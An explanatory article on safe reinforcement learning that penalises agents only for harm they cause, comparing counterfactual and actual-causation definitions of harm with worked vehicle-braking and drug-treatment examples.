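# Counterfactual reasoning for constraining harm in safe reinforcement learning

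## Why ordinary safety constraints penalise agents for unavoidable harm

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program, called the agent, acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits on how the agent may earn that reward, such as forbidding a vehicle to hit anything. The common way to enforce such a limit is to penalise every violation. Counterfactual reasoning, which concerns what would have happened had something been different, supports a narrower rule that penalises the agent only for violations it caused or made worse. Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker (2024) brought this rule into constrained reinforcement learning in *Do No Harm*, and to their knowledge were the first to do so.

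The common rule penalises an agent even when it cannot avoid harm, as a simulated truck shows. The truck starts 6 metres from a wall, moving at 10 metres per second, and its brakes can slow it by at most 5 metres per second each second. It needs 10 metres to stop, so it hits the wall at about 6.3 metres per second with full braking and at 10 with none. Ordinary training records a violation in both cases and increases the penalty. That would be sensible if a better policy could prevent the collision, but none can, so the penalty keeps growing.

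### The decision problem and its safety limit

Researchers usually describe such a task as a Markov decision process, a model of decisions taken one step at a time. At step t the environment is in a state sₜ (the truck's position and speed, say) and the agent chooses an action aₜ. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A reward function r assigns a number to each state and action. The agent's policy π is the rule that picks its actions. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, so with γ = 0.99 a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. Training aims to find the policy that maximises the expected discounted total reward, E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)]. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the standard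 objective.

A constrained Markov decision process adds safety costs and a limit on them. In its classical form, the expected total cost Jc(π) must not exceed a limit d, so an agent can break the safety requirement at some steps and still keep its total under the limit. Vaskov and colleagues therefore use a stricter constraint, E[max γᵗ g(sₜ)] ≤ 0, where the maximum is taken over all the steps of an episode. The violation function g is positive when a state breaks the safety requirement, and larger when the breach is worse.

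The stricter form of the constraint makes no allowance for bad luck. In an endless episode, discounting shrinks even a generous safety margin towards zero, so a safe episode adds almost nothing to the average and cannot offset a crash in another. If a crash is unavoidable from one starting position in a hundred, no policy satisfies the constraint.

### A penalty weight that never settles

The usual way to solve a constrained problem is the method of Lagrange multipliers, which adds the constraint to the objective as a penalty. Training then maximises J(π) − λ(Jc(π) − d), where J(π) is the expected reward and the multiplier λ is the weight on the penalty. After each round of policy training, the algorithm automatically replaces λ with λ + α(Jc(π) − d), where α is a step size, and never lets it fall below zero. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement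 Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the multiplier rises while the cost Jc(π) exceeds the limit d and falls once the cost drops below it.

Suppose each crash has a cost of 1, the limit is a crash in 10% of episodes, and α = 1. The table shows two invented training runs. In the first, a good enough driver could avoid every crash. In the second, 30% of the episodes start too close to the wall to avoid a crash.

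| Update | Crash rate, all crashes avoidable | λ afterwards | Crash rate, 30% of starts hopeless | λ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.40 | 50% | 0.40 |
| 2 | 30% | 0.60 | 35% | 0.65 |
| 3 | 15% | 0.65 | 30% | 0.85 |
| 4 | 10% | 0.65 | 30% | 1.05 |
| 5 | 5% | 0.60 | 30% | 1.25 |

In the first run λ levels off and starts to fall. In the second, the policy avoids every avoidable crash by the third update, yet λ keeps rising by 0.2 per update and passes 200 at the thousandth. At that weight the agent should give up two units of reward to prevent one extra crash in a hundred episodes, and by the ten-thousandth update it should give up twenty. Training also estimates the crash rate from a limited sample of episodes, and λ magnifies the random error in that estimate until the error outweighs the reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists an overly large multiplier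 among the causes of policies too cautious to be useful. Vaskov and colleagues write that penalties for unavoidable violations make the multipliers "increase indefinitely and destabilize learning".

The theory behind the method does not cover this case. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that solving the penalised problem gives the same optimal value as solving the constrained one. The proof assumes Slater's condition, which requires that some policy satisfy every constraint with some margin. No such policy exists for the truck's 6-metre start.

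*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that some finite penalty on failure is enough to make the optimal controller safe, and that any larger penalty works just as well. But the proof covers only systems without randomness in which failure can be avoided from every starting state, and it describes the optimal solution rather than the process of finding it. Massiani and colleagues warn that in practice a very large penalty can lead to poor exploration and make the problem numerically ill-behaved.

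Multipliers are hard to keep steady even when the constraint is achievable. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that the ordinary update behaves like integral control, because λ is in effect a running total of past violations. It reacts late and then overshoots, so the agent swings between being too reckless and too cautious. They damp the swings by making λ also depend on the current violation and how fast it is changing. This helps when λ has a value to settle at, but in the second run of the table there is no such value.

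### States from which a crash is already certain

The truck has not yet broken any rule when it is 6 metres from the wall. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes states that satisfy the constraint now from states from which the policy will keep satisfying it. The viability kernel is the set of states from which some sequence of actions can still avoid every violation. Once a vehicle leaves the kernel, nothing it does can prevent a violation, although the violation may come some time later.

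A vehicle heading towards a wall too wide to steer around is outside the kernel if it is closer to the wall than its stopping distance. At speed v and constant deceleration b, it takes v/b seconds to stop and its average speed is v/2, so its stopping distance is v²/2b. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (Ma, Guan and colleagues, 2021) uses this example with a braking limit of 5 metres per second squared, which gives a stopping distance of 10 metres at 10 metres per second and 40 metres at 20.

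Stopping distance depends on the road as well as the speed. In one simulation, Vaskov and colleagues vary the friction coefficient between 0.3 and 1.0. If friction alone limits the brakes, a vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second needs about 17 metres to stop at the lowest friction and about 5 metres at the highest. The same speed and distance can therefore lie inside the kernel on a high-friction surface but outside it on a slippery one.

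The formal definition counts a state as viable if, for every possible course of the random events, some sequence of actions avoids violating the constraint. This is lenient, because the actions that succeed may differ from one course of events to the next. A state can count as viable because swerving left works in one case and swerving right works in the other, even if the agent cannot tell which case it is in.

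Starting every training episode inside the kernel, for instance with the vehicle at rest and clear of obstacles, is a poor remedy for two reasons, according to Vaskov and colleagues. First, an agent that always starts in comfortable conditions rarely or never visits some parts of the kernel's boundary, such as a fast approach with barely enough room to stop, and it may behave unsafely when it finally meets one. Second, the designer controls only the start of the episode. If a car pulls out 25 metres ahead of a truck travelling at 20 metres per second, the truck is outside the kernel through no action of its own. The remedy is also hard to apply, because computing the true kernel analytically was intractable in their two test environments.

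Other researchers have tried to handle constraints that cannot all be satisfied, rather than avoid them. Andrews, Carpentier and Sathya (2026), in *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning*, trained a toy car to copy an expert driver under two rules: brake hard enough to stop before a visible pedestrian, and keep total acceleration under a ceiling. When the pedestrian appears late, the two rules conflict. The expert hit the pedestrian in 18% of runs, a policy trained with equal weight on both rules in 14%, and a policy trained on the acceleration rule alone in 31%. A policy that prioritised the braking rule and then broke the acceleration rule as little as possible hit the pedestrian in none of its runs. This approach works well when one of the rules can be relaxed, but it does not help the truck, which is limited by the physical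 strength of its brakes.

Ma and colleagues instead used a neural network to learn a separate multiplier for each state. They show that the multiplier's gradient is always positive from a hopeless state, so they treat a state as hopeless when its multiplier exceeds a chosen threshold. In a simulated navigation task, their agent had 3 dangerous episodes in 100 tests, against 52 for a standard method with a single multiplier, but earned slightly less reward. The network is hard to train steadily, and it can spread heavy penalties from a hazard to safe states nearby.

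### Replaying the same episode with a different action

All of these repairs work with the rules or with whole regions of states. But deciding how much to penalise a particular crash requires knowing what a different action would have achieved in the same episode. The standard tool for this is the structural causal model. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) defines it by four parts: the variables inside the model, the background variables outside it, a function that determines each inside variable from its causes, and a probability distribution over the background variables.

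Any Markov decision process can be written in this form, as Vaskov and colleagues and *Look Back* (2026) both note. Each transition becomes sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ, ξₜ), where f is deterministic and all the randomness comes from the exogenous noise ξₜ, such as road friction, which the agent's action does not affect.

With the model in this form, computing a counterfactual takes three steps. Suppose a truck travelling at 10 metres per second is 20 metres from a wall. It continues at that speed for one second, brakes fully with 10 metres left, and hits the wall at 6.3 metres per second.

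1. Infer the noise. The log shows that full braking took off only 3 metres per second each second, so the road was slippery.
2. Change the action. Let the truck brake fully from the start, 20 metres out.
3. Predict the outcome. On this same slippery road the truck needs 16.7 metres, so it stops with 3.3 metres to spare.

The crash was avoidable, and the late braking caused it.

A forecast leaves out the first step of counterfactual reasoning. According to *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026), both procedures fix the action and run the model forward, but a forecast draws the noise from its prior distribution, while a counterfactual draws it from its distribution given what happened. Bareinboim and colleagues contrast asking whether a hard brake will avoid an accident, which calls for a forecast, with asking whether it was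 the hard brake that prevented an accident on one past occasion, which calls for a counterfactual.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) show in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* how much the omitted step can matter. In their main example, a car approaches an intersection and another car comes out of a side street. They ask what the first car's camera would have recorded if the first car had accelerated. The other car would still have come out, but a video model given only the footage from before it appeared lacks this information and tends to generate a plausible street with no car in it.

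To measure the error, researchers built 186 such cases in the driving simulator CARLA, where they could replay the same scene with a different action and record the true outcome. They scored each generated video from 0, if it matched a run without the event, to 1, if it matched the simulator's replay. Forecasts from two driving models averaged between 0.24 and 0.38. When the researchers gave the models evidence from what had actually happened, without retraining them, the averages rose to between 0.64 and 0.70. The test covers only about a second of driving, and the other vehicles follow fixed scripts, so it does not establish how well the method works when other drivers react.

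The same omission makes a safety penalty count unavoidable harm against the agent. Suppose the truck on the slippery road now starts 12 metres from the wall. A forecast averaged over all kinds of road would suggest that prompt braking usually avoids the crash, so a penalty based on it would attribute the whole impact to the agent. But the counterfactual for this road is an impact at 5.3 metres per second even with immediate full braking. If the learned policy waits half a second before braking and the truck hits the wall at 7.6 metres per second, the policy has added only the difference between the two impacts.

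Vaskov and colleagues use a constraint that compares the learned policy with a default policy, such as braking hard, under the same noise, and penalises only the amount by which the learned policy did worse. The truck that starts 6 metres from the wall and brakes at once therefore incurs no penalty. Some policy can always meet this constraint, since copying the default adds no harm, so the multiplier no longer has to grow without bound.

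## Deciding what counts as harm

A rule that penalises an agent only for the harm it adds needs a definition of harm. The definition most widely accepted among philosophers is the counterfactual comparative account. On this account, an action harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, had the agent not performed it, and benefits her if she would have been worse off. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) turned this account into a formula that a learning algorithm can use.

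Richens and colleagues also made the definition of harm more general. Its usual wording suggests a comparison with doing nothing, but they compare with a default action that whoever applies the formula must specify. The default might be a placebo for a drug, or full braking for a truck approaching a wall.

### Harm and benefit as formulas

Suppose an agent takes action a in context x, which covers everything the action cannot affect, and the outcome is y. Let U be the utility, a number for how good the result is for the person concerned. Write ā for the default action and Y(ā) for the outcome it would have produced. The harm is then

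h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y(ā) = y* | a, x, y) · max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

where the sum runs over every outcome y* that the default might have had. The probability is conditional on what actually happened, so it includes the step of inferring the noise from the record. The maximum sets the harm to zero whenever the default would have done no better. The formula for benefit, b, is the same with the two utilities swapped.

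For the truck that braked half a second late on the slippery road, the record determines the friction, so only one y* is possible. If utility is minus the impact speed, the harm is 7.6 − 5.3 = 2.3.

Before acting, an agent can only use the expected harm, which averages h over the action's possible outcomes. Richens and colleagues illustrate expected harm with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. A gentle drug cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. A risky drug cures 80% and kills the remaining 20% through an allergic reaction. With either drug, therefore, 80% of patients recover.

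The harm calculation uses a structural causal model with three independent patient traits. Half of patients are robust enough to recover untreated, 40% are resistant to the gentle drug, and 20% are allergic to the risky one. Utility is 1 for survival and 0 for death, and the default is no treatment.

| | Gentle drug | Risky drug |
|---|---|---|
| Recover with the drug | 80% | 80% |
| Would have died untreated, recover with the drug | 30% | 40% |
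| Would have recovered untreated, die with the drug | 0% | 10% |
| Expected benefit minus expected harm | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Expected harm is 0 for the gentle drug and 0.1 for the risky one, although an ordinary trial would find no difference between them. The 0.1 figure depends on the assumption that allergy and robustness are independent. If the allergy occurred only in patients who would have died anyway, the risky drug would harm nobody. If it occurred only in robust patients, the harm would be 0.2. The recovery rate would be 80% in every case.

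The bottom row of the table follows from a theorem:

E[U | a] − E[U | ā] = E[b | a] − E[h | a]

An action's expected utility minus the default's always equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm. For a fixed value of the noise, let z be the utility of the action's outcome minus the utility of the default's outcome. The benefit is then max{0, z} and the harm is max{0, −z}, so benefit minus harm is z. Averaging over the noise gives the result.

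### Giving harm extra weight

An agent that maximises expected utility is therefore indifferent to harm as such. It will accept any amount of extra harm in exchange for slightly more extra benefit. To change this, Richens and colleagues replace the utility with a harm-penalised utility:

V(a, x, y) = U(a, x, y) − λh(a, x, y)

The weight λ sets how averse to harm the agent should be. It stays fixed during training, unlike the Lagrange multiplier, which has the same symbol. An agent with weight λ accepts one more unit of expected harm only if it brings at least 1 + λ units of expected benefit. The gentle drug scores 0.8 and the risky drug scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so the agent prefers the gentle one whenever λ is positive.

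Harm aversion is different from ordinary caution. In another example, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a clever trade that adds a certain $10, or cancel the investment and return the $80. The default is to leave it alone. An assistant that maximises the expected return multiplies the investment by 20, which turns a possible loss of $100 into one of $2,000. An assistant with a penalty on variance never makes the clever trade, however large the penalty. It scales the investment or cancels it, because the penalty also covers market swings that would have happened anyway, just as a truck might be penalised for an unavoidable crash. A harm-averse assistant makes the clever trade once λ, the weight on harm, exceeds about 12, but below that it too multiplies the investment by 20.

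In a single hospital, a designer can get the same effect without counterfactuals by writing a reward that scores a death after the risky drug as worse than a death after the gentle one. But Richens and colleagues prove that no fixed function of context, action and outcome works everywhere. For any such function, there is some change in how actions lead to outcomes after which maximising it can select a needlessly harmful action, even if the agent retrains. An action is needlessly harmful if another action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. The theorem requires at least two alternatives to the default and a person whose preferences depend on outcomes as well as actions. It does not establish how likely such a change is in practice.

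Harm can sometimes be greatly reduced with little loss of benefit. In a model fitted to trials of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, a dose somewhat below the most effective one cut expected harm by 90% and the treatment effect by only 2%. Both figures depend on the model, since nobody can observe the same patient at two doses.

The formula weighs each harm by its size. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) measures the frequency and size of harm separately. Its harm rate is the probability that an action turns out worse than a reference action would have, and its harm value is the expected loss. In one example, four patients each face two decisions between surgery and medication. Operating both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but half of the operations do worse than medication would have. Operating only the first time gives 29 and halves the harm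 rate. One reason to prefer the size-weighted measure for a vehicle is that a harm rate would count a scraped bumper and a fatal collision equally.

Both measures depend on how the outcomes of two different actions are related in the same case, and data alone do not reveal this. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves that observing an AI system also does not reveal how much harm its internal model attributes to its decisions.

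### A rival definition based on actual causes

In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) reject two parts of this approach. The first is the but-for test of causation, under which an action causes an outcome only if the outcome would have been different without the action. They instead use the more flexible test of actual causation, under which an action is a cause if the outcome changes when the action is changed and some other variables are held at their actual values.

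They also replace the default action with a default utility, a level of well-being against which to judge the outcome. An action harms someone if it meets two conditions, and strictly harms her if it also meets a third:

- **H1:** The actual outcome has a lower utility than the default utility.
- **H2:** There is an alternative action such that taking the actual action, rather than the alternative, caused the actual outcome rather than a better one.
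- **H3:** The alternative, with nothing held fixed, would not have led to a worse outcome.

Their main example is a self-driving car that detects a stationary car ahead on a highway. It will hit the stationary car within 8 seconds, but it is designed to give its driver, Bob, 10 seconds to take over. It therefore steers into the safety fence without alerting Bob, and he is injured. His utility is 0.5. It would have been 0 if his car had hit the stationary car, and 1 if he had escaped unhurt. The default utility is 1.

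Suppose first that the car could only carry on or hit the fence. H1 holds because 0.5 is less than 1. The test for H2 changes the action to carrying on but holds fixed the fact that the car did not hit the stationary car. With neither collision Bob is unhurt, so steering into the fence caused his injury and H2 holds. H3 fails because carrying on would actually have led to the worse collision. The car therefore harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him, and its manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified.

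Bob replies that he would have swerved around the stationary car if his own car had warned him. If he is right, warning him was a third possible action, with a utility of 1. Compared with that action, what his car did meets all three conditions, so his car strictly harmed him.

Richens and colleagues' formula gives different answers. If the default is to carry on, the harm is max{0, 0 − 0.5} = 0 and the benefit is 0.5. If the default is to alert Bob, the harm is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

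| Actions the car could take | Harm by actual causation | Strict harm by actual causation | Harm if the default is to carry on | Harm if the default is to alert Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on, hit the fence | Yes | No | 0 | Does not apply |
| Carry on, hit the fence, alert Bob | Yes | Yes | 0 | 0.5 |

Adding the option of an alert is enough to produce strict harm, because strict harm is defined over every available action. Under the default-action formula, the new option makes no difference unless someone chooses it as the default. Beckers and colleagues trace the disagreement to whether alerting Bob was a real option, but they do not claim to settle who is right.

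*Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) also measures the amount of harm. If o is the actual outcome, o′ the better outcome in H2 and u₀ the default utility, the harm is max{0, min(u₀, U(o′)) − U(o)}, using the alternative that gives the largest value. Because of the minimum, a shortfall from the default counts as harm only to the extent that an alternative would have reduced it. For example, the customary tip on a $100 meal is $20, but a diner who has only $5 and leaves all of it does not harm the waiter. If she leaves $1, the harm is the $4 she kept, or 0.04 on the paper's scale.

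This version leaves out H3 for simplicity, so it assigns the car a harm of 0.5 for hitting the fence even when alerting Bob was impossible. Training with a penalty based on this version, unlike one based on the strict version, would punish the car for taking the best action it had, which a counterfactual penalty is supposed to avoid.

Actual causation is also harder to compute. In the worst case, the time needed to search for variables to hold fixed grows exponentially with the number of variables. Beckers and colleagues expect most practical models to be small enough that this won't matter. Richens and colleagues reply that even their simple model of drug doses has a continuous range of actions and outcomes, so checking every combination is impossible.

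### Harm that would have happened anyway

In 2012 the philosopher Ben Bradley called harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" and singled out two problems as very serious. One is pre-emption, in which an action causes a bad outcome that something else was about to cause anyway. In Bradley's example, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. He would have died either way, so by the but-for test the heart attack did not harm him, which seems wrong.

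Actual causation handles the case easily. The cannonball did not kill Batman, because he was already dead. If we hold fixed that the cannonball did not kill him and remove the heart attack, he lives. The heart attack therefore caused his death and harmed him.

Richens and colleagues get the same result with path-specific harm, an extension of their formula that follows an action's effect along chosen causal routes only and keeps everything on the other routes as it actually was. In their version, Alice steals Bob's golf clubs just before Eve would have stolen them. Alice's theft affects Bob directly, and it also stops Eve from stealing the clubs. If the comparison includes both routes, Bob loses his clubs either way and the total harm is 0. If it includes only the direct route, Eve still doesn't steal, so Bob would keep his clubs without Alice's theft and the direct harm is 1.

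Beckers and colleagues object that modellers can tailor the result by choosing the routes, and they ask for a principled way to choose. Richens and colleagues answer that some freedom is unavoidable, and give two examples. In the first, Alice steals $1 of Bob's $2, which prevents Eve from stealing both dollars. In the second, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who cannot reach them in time, shoots him to spare him the pain. Intuitively, Alice harms Bob in the first example but not in the second. Yet both have the same causal model, with a direct harm of 1 and a total harm of 0. Any formula that uses only the causal model and the utilities must treat them alike, so something else has to determine which harm is relevant.

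Definitions based on actual causation can also count an act as harmful when it seems not to be. Richens and colleagues describe a soldier drowning in a river while two enemy sharpshooters watch. One will shoot him if his officer attempts a rescue, and the other will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank and the soldier dies. A rescue attempt could not have saved him. But if we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter did not fire, a rescue would have succeeded, so the officer harmed him according to H1 and H2.

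In the journal version of their paper, *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2024), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern concede that actual causation is not yet "a fully solved problem". They give a simpler case of the same kind, in which an officer commands one loyal soldier and one spy who does the opposite of every order. Whether or not the officer orders them to shoot, one of them kills the victim. Giving the order seems to cause the death, but it is much less clear that withholding it does. They suggest that norms about giving such orders might distinguish the two cases, but do not resolve the problem.

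Vaskov and colleagues' constraint compares whole outcomes, so it measures total harm. That suits training, where the aim is to leave people better off, but someone investigating a particular crash may care more about direct harm. If a driver hits a pedestrian a moment before another car would have hit her, the driver causes no total harm, but most people would still say the driver harmed her.

### Harming and failing to help

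The other problem Bradley raises is that a counterfactual comparison can count every failure to benefit someone as a harm. For example, Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, but it sounds odd to say that Batman harmed him.

Both definitions avoid this result through their choice of baseline. Richens and colleagues take giving nothing as the default action, so keeping the clubs does no harm. If Batman were a shop assistant and Robin had already paid, the default would be to hand over the clubs, and keeping them would be harmful. Beckers and colleagues set the default utility at the level of having no clubs, so H1 fails. They would set it higher if Robin were a professional golfer's caddy who had received new clubs every season. Similarly, they hold that withholding a tip harms a waiter in the United States,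 where waiters depend on tips, but not in European countries where nobody expects one. In all these cases, the baseline comes from social expectations, not from either definition.

Using a default utility and using a default action can lead to different judgments about harm when several people act. Richens and colleagues imagine that Eve plans to rob Bob but would not dare if he were holding a golf club. Alice, who doesn't know this, decides not to give Bob her clubs, and Eve robs him. The robbery counts as harm only if Bob's default utility is higher than his utility after being robbed. But then Alice's decision also meets H1 and H2, so she has harmed him too. Default actions avoid this problem because each person can have a separate one. Alice's is keeping her clubs, and Eve's is not robbing anyone.

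### Whether the default can be harmful

Measuring harm against a default action has its own weakness, because the default action's harm is always zero. Beckers and colleagues describe a doctor who follows clinical guidelines and prescribes a drug, and the patient has a rare and severe allergic reaction to it. If following the guidelines is the default, the formula gives zero harm, although the doctor plainly harmed the patient.

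Richens and colleagues reply that this misreads the default, which is a point of comparison and does not imply moral approval. Any action does zero harm compared with itself, just as any drug has zero effect compared with itself. To determine whether the prescription harmed the patient, one should compare it with no treatment, which gives a positive harm. They add that the rival definition has a similar gap, since under it no action can be harmful if the person ends up at or above the default utility. If Alice steals money from Bob and a colleague replaces it, Bob is back at his default, so the theft counts as harmless.

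Beckers and colleagues use the gentle and risky drugs to argue against comparing each drug only with no treatment. Under that comparison, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody, so anyone trying to minimise harm would rather withhold treatment than give the risky drug. They prefer to compare all three options at once and to set the default utility at being cured. By their count, the gentle drug harms 16% of patients, because 20% die after taking it and the risky drug would have cured 80% of those. The risky drug harms the 20% of patients it kills, including those whom the disease would have killed anyway.

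Richens and colleagues think this misuses the word "harm". Doctors normally call a drug that works less well than another less effective, and call it harmful only if it does worse than no treatment. Their decision rule also weighs harm against utility instead of minimising harm alone. With a harm-penalised utility, treating nobody scores 0.5 and the risky drug scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so withholding treatment scores higher only when λ is greater than 3, which means the agent requires more than four units of benefit for each unit of harm. Some regulators might want such a ratio, but they would have to choose it explicitly.

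A policy that copies the default policy always satisfies a harm constraint in reinforcement learning. If the default policy drives poorly, the constraint permits every crash that it would have had. The constraint's protection therefore depends on choosing a good default.

### When comparisons go in a circle

In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) raise a different objection, about choices among more than two options. Their hypothetical example has three ways of managing latent tuberculosis, an infection without active disease. They rank six outcomes from death (utility 1) to a cure without side effects (utility 6).

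| Option | Worse outcome (utility) | Better outcome (utility) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | Death (1), probability 1/6 | Latent tuberculosis (4), probability 5/6 | 3.5 |
| Strong antibiotics | Extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis (2), probability 1/2 | Cure with side effects (5), probability 1/2 | 3.5 |
| Weak antibiotics | Multidrug-resistant tuberculosis (3), probability 5/6 | Cure without side effects (6), probability 1/6 | 3.5 |

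Suppose doctors start with no treatment as the standard of care and replace the standard whenever a new option is at least as likely to benefit a patient as to harm her. Strong antibiotics harm only patients who would have stayed at latent tuberculosis without treatment but develop extensively drug-resistant disease with it. Trials do not show what would happen to the same patient under both options, but they do limit the probability of this harm to between 1/3 and 1/2. Benefit is at least as likely as harm, so the doctors switch to strong antibiotics.

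Next the doctors compare weak antibiotics with strong ones. The probability of harm is again between 1/3 and 1/2, so they switch again, this time to weak antibiotics. But compared with no treatment, weak antibiotics leave between 2/3 and 5/6 of patients worse off. By the same rule, the doctors should go back to no treatment, where they began.

The example adapts a known puzzle about three dice, whose faces are 1, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4; 2, 2, 2, 5, 5, 5; and 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 6. The dice have the same average, yet each one usually loses to the next, and the last usually loses to the first. The circle arises because the rule counts wins and ignores their size, so escaping death counts for no more than avoiding nausea.

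Sawant and Stensrud recommend an "interventionist" definition, under which an option is harmful if its expected utility is lower than that of the standard of care. All three options have an expected utility of 3.5, so none is harmful. The ranking changes with the utilities assigned to the outcomes. If these are 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10 from worst to best, strong antibiotics rank first, but if they are 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10, no treatment does. Once the utilities are fixed, though, the ranking cannot be circular, and an ordinary trial provides all the data needed to calculate it.

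This approach can't make the distinction that motivated counterfactual harm. The gentle and risky drugs have the same expected utility, so an interventionist has no reason to prefer either. In driving, a new policy that prevented ten crashes and caused ten equally bad ones would have an interventionist harm of zero, but its counterfactual harm would include all ten new crashes. Beckers and colleagues describe a similar disagreement among statisticians about personalised medicine. Some defend comparing average outcomes, while others want to give extra weight to the probability of harm.

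The tuberculosis example is also a weaker objection to the formula of Richens and colleagues than it may seem, because the options rank in a circle only if the standard of care changes after each comparison. With a fixed default, each option has a single harm score, so the ranking is consistent whether harm is measured by its probability or by its expected size. If the default is always no treatment and a patient's outcomes under different options are independent, the probability of harm is 0 for no treatment, 42% for strong antibiotics and 69% for weak ones. Expected harm weighted by size is 0, 0.83 and 0.69, respectively, so the two measures disagree about which antibiotic is worse.

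Weighting harm by its size protects against cycling between options even when the default changes. Suppose doctors adopt a new option only if its harm-penalised utility, measured against the current default, is higher than the default's own expected utility. The penalty can only lower the new option's score, so each switch must raise expected utility, and the doctors can never return to an option they have left. The risk of cycling is greatest for a developer who makes each newly trained policy the default for the next one and counts crashes without regard to severity. Each new policy could look like an improvement on the last, and the developer could end up back at the first.

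## Choosing the default policy

The default policy determines how strict a harm constraint is. Vaskov and colleagues assume that the designer can supply a policy that avoids violations when possible and otherwise reduces their severity, as a vehicle does by braking before an unavoidable impact. The policy must also give a sensible action in every state, because training replays it from each state the agent visits, including many that a careful driver would never have reached.

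Shields, which replace an agent's unsafe actions with safe ones, rely on a similar policy called a backup policy. In *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) also require this policy to bring the system to a set of safe resting states within a fixed time and then keep it there. Braking does not always meet this requirement. In one of their simulations, a robot shares a corridor with an obstacle that fills the whole width and moves at 3 metres per second, twice the robot's top speed. Stopping in the corridor would not prevent a collision, so the backup policy drives the robot into a side pocket to wait.

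A poor default policy makes a shield interfere too often and a harm constraint too lenient. A shield lets the agent act only while the default, serving as a backup policy, could still rescue it. In a highway simulation, the backup policy was to move to an empty lane on the far side of an occupied one. Two types of shield left the normal controller in charge only 61% and 68% of the time, although the car's own lane was clear. A harm constraint uses the default only for comparison. If the default lane change would have hit the car alongside, the constraint would allow the agent to cause an equally severe collision.

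### Five possible defaults

**Full braking** is the simplest default policy. It requires no training data, and a vehicle can brake at almost any moment. Vaskov and colleagues used it for a simulated tractor-trailer, with the wheels held at their current angle. But if the vehicle is already turning, holding that angle can carry it into something beside the road.

**Braking while steering to the centre** was the default policy for a rover in a U-shaped corridor, where the main danger is hitting a wall. Steering uses some of the grip that braking needs. If the tyres can provide an acceleration of 5 metres per second squared and steering takes 3, only 4 is left for braking, because 3² + 4² = 5². This increases the stopping distance from 10 metres per second from 10 metres to 12.5 metres.

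**Reachability analysis** works backwards from the violations to compute the viability kernel and the actions that keep the vehicle inside it. Within its model, the resulting policy avoids every avoidable violation. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) points out that a shield based on this method only has to evaluate a precomputed function at runtime. Computing that function is difficult for a system with many variables. A grid with 100 points per variable has 100 million points for a robot described by four variables, and 10¹⁶ for the eight-variable car model that Kim and colleagues use.

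**Behaviour cloning** trains a policy to imitate recorded human driving. The public can understand this standard, but the policy also copies people's mistakes, and ordinary recordings contain few emergencies. If the default perfectly copied the expert driver in Andrews and colleagues' toy-car experiment, the expert's collisions with the pedestrian would not count as harm.

**The policy already in use** is a natural default for an upgrade, since every case in which the new policy does worse than the old one then counts as harm. Li and colleagues allow this choice by defining harm relative to a reference policy as well as a single action. But an existing policy can be poor. In their test on 8,916 synthetic HIV patients, they estimated that the historical treatment policy did worse than a fixed reference treatment in 38% of decisions, compared with 34% for choosing treatments at random. They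 approximated the historical policy by how often each treatment occurred overall, so the estimate doesn't reflect how well the policy matched treatments to patients.

### When braking fails and swerving works

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second on a wet road and a stationary obstacle appears 30 metres ahead. The car can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 40 metres to stop. With immediate full braking it hits the obstacle at √(20² − 2 × 5 × 30) = 10 metres per second.

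Suppose the car can instead accelerate sideways at 4 metres per second squared and must move 2 metres sideways to clear the obstacle. If we treat the car as a point, moving a distance y sideways at acceleration a takes √(2y/a) seconds, which here is 1 second. The car travels 20 metres forward in that time, so it is clear 10 metres before it reaches the obstacle. Straightening out takes another second and another 2 metres of sideways movement. The whole manoeuvre shifts the car by 4 metres, about the width of a lane, so the next lane must be empty.

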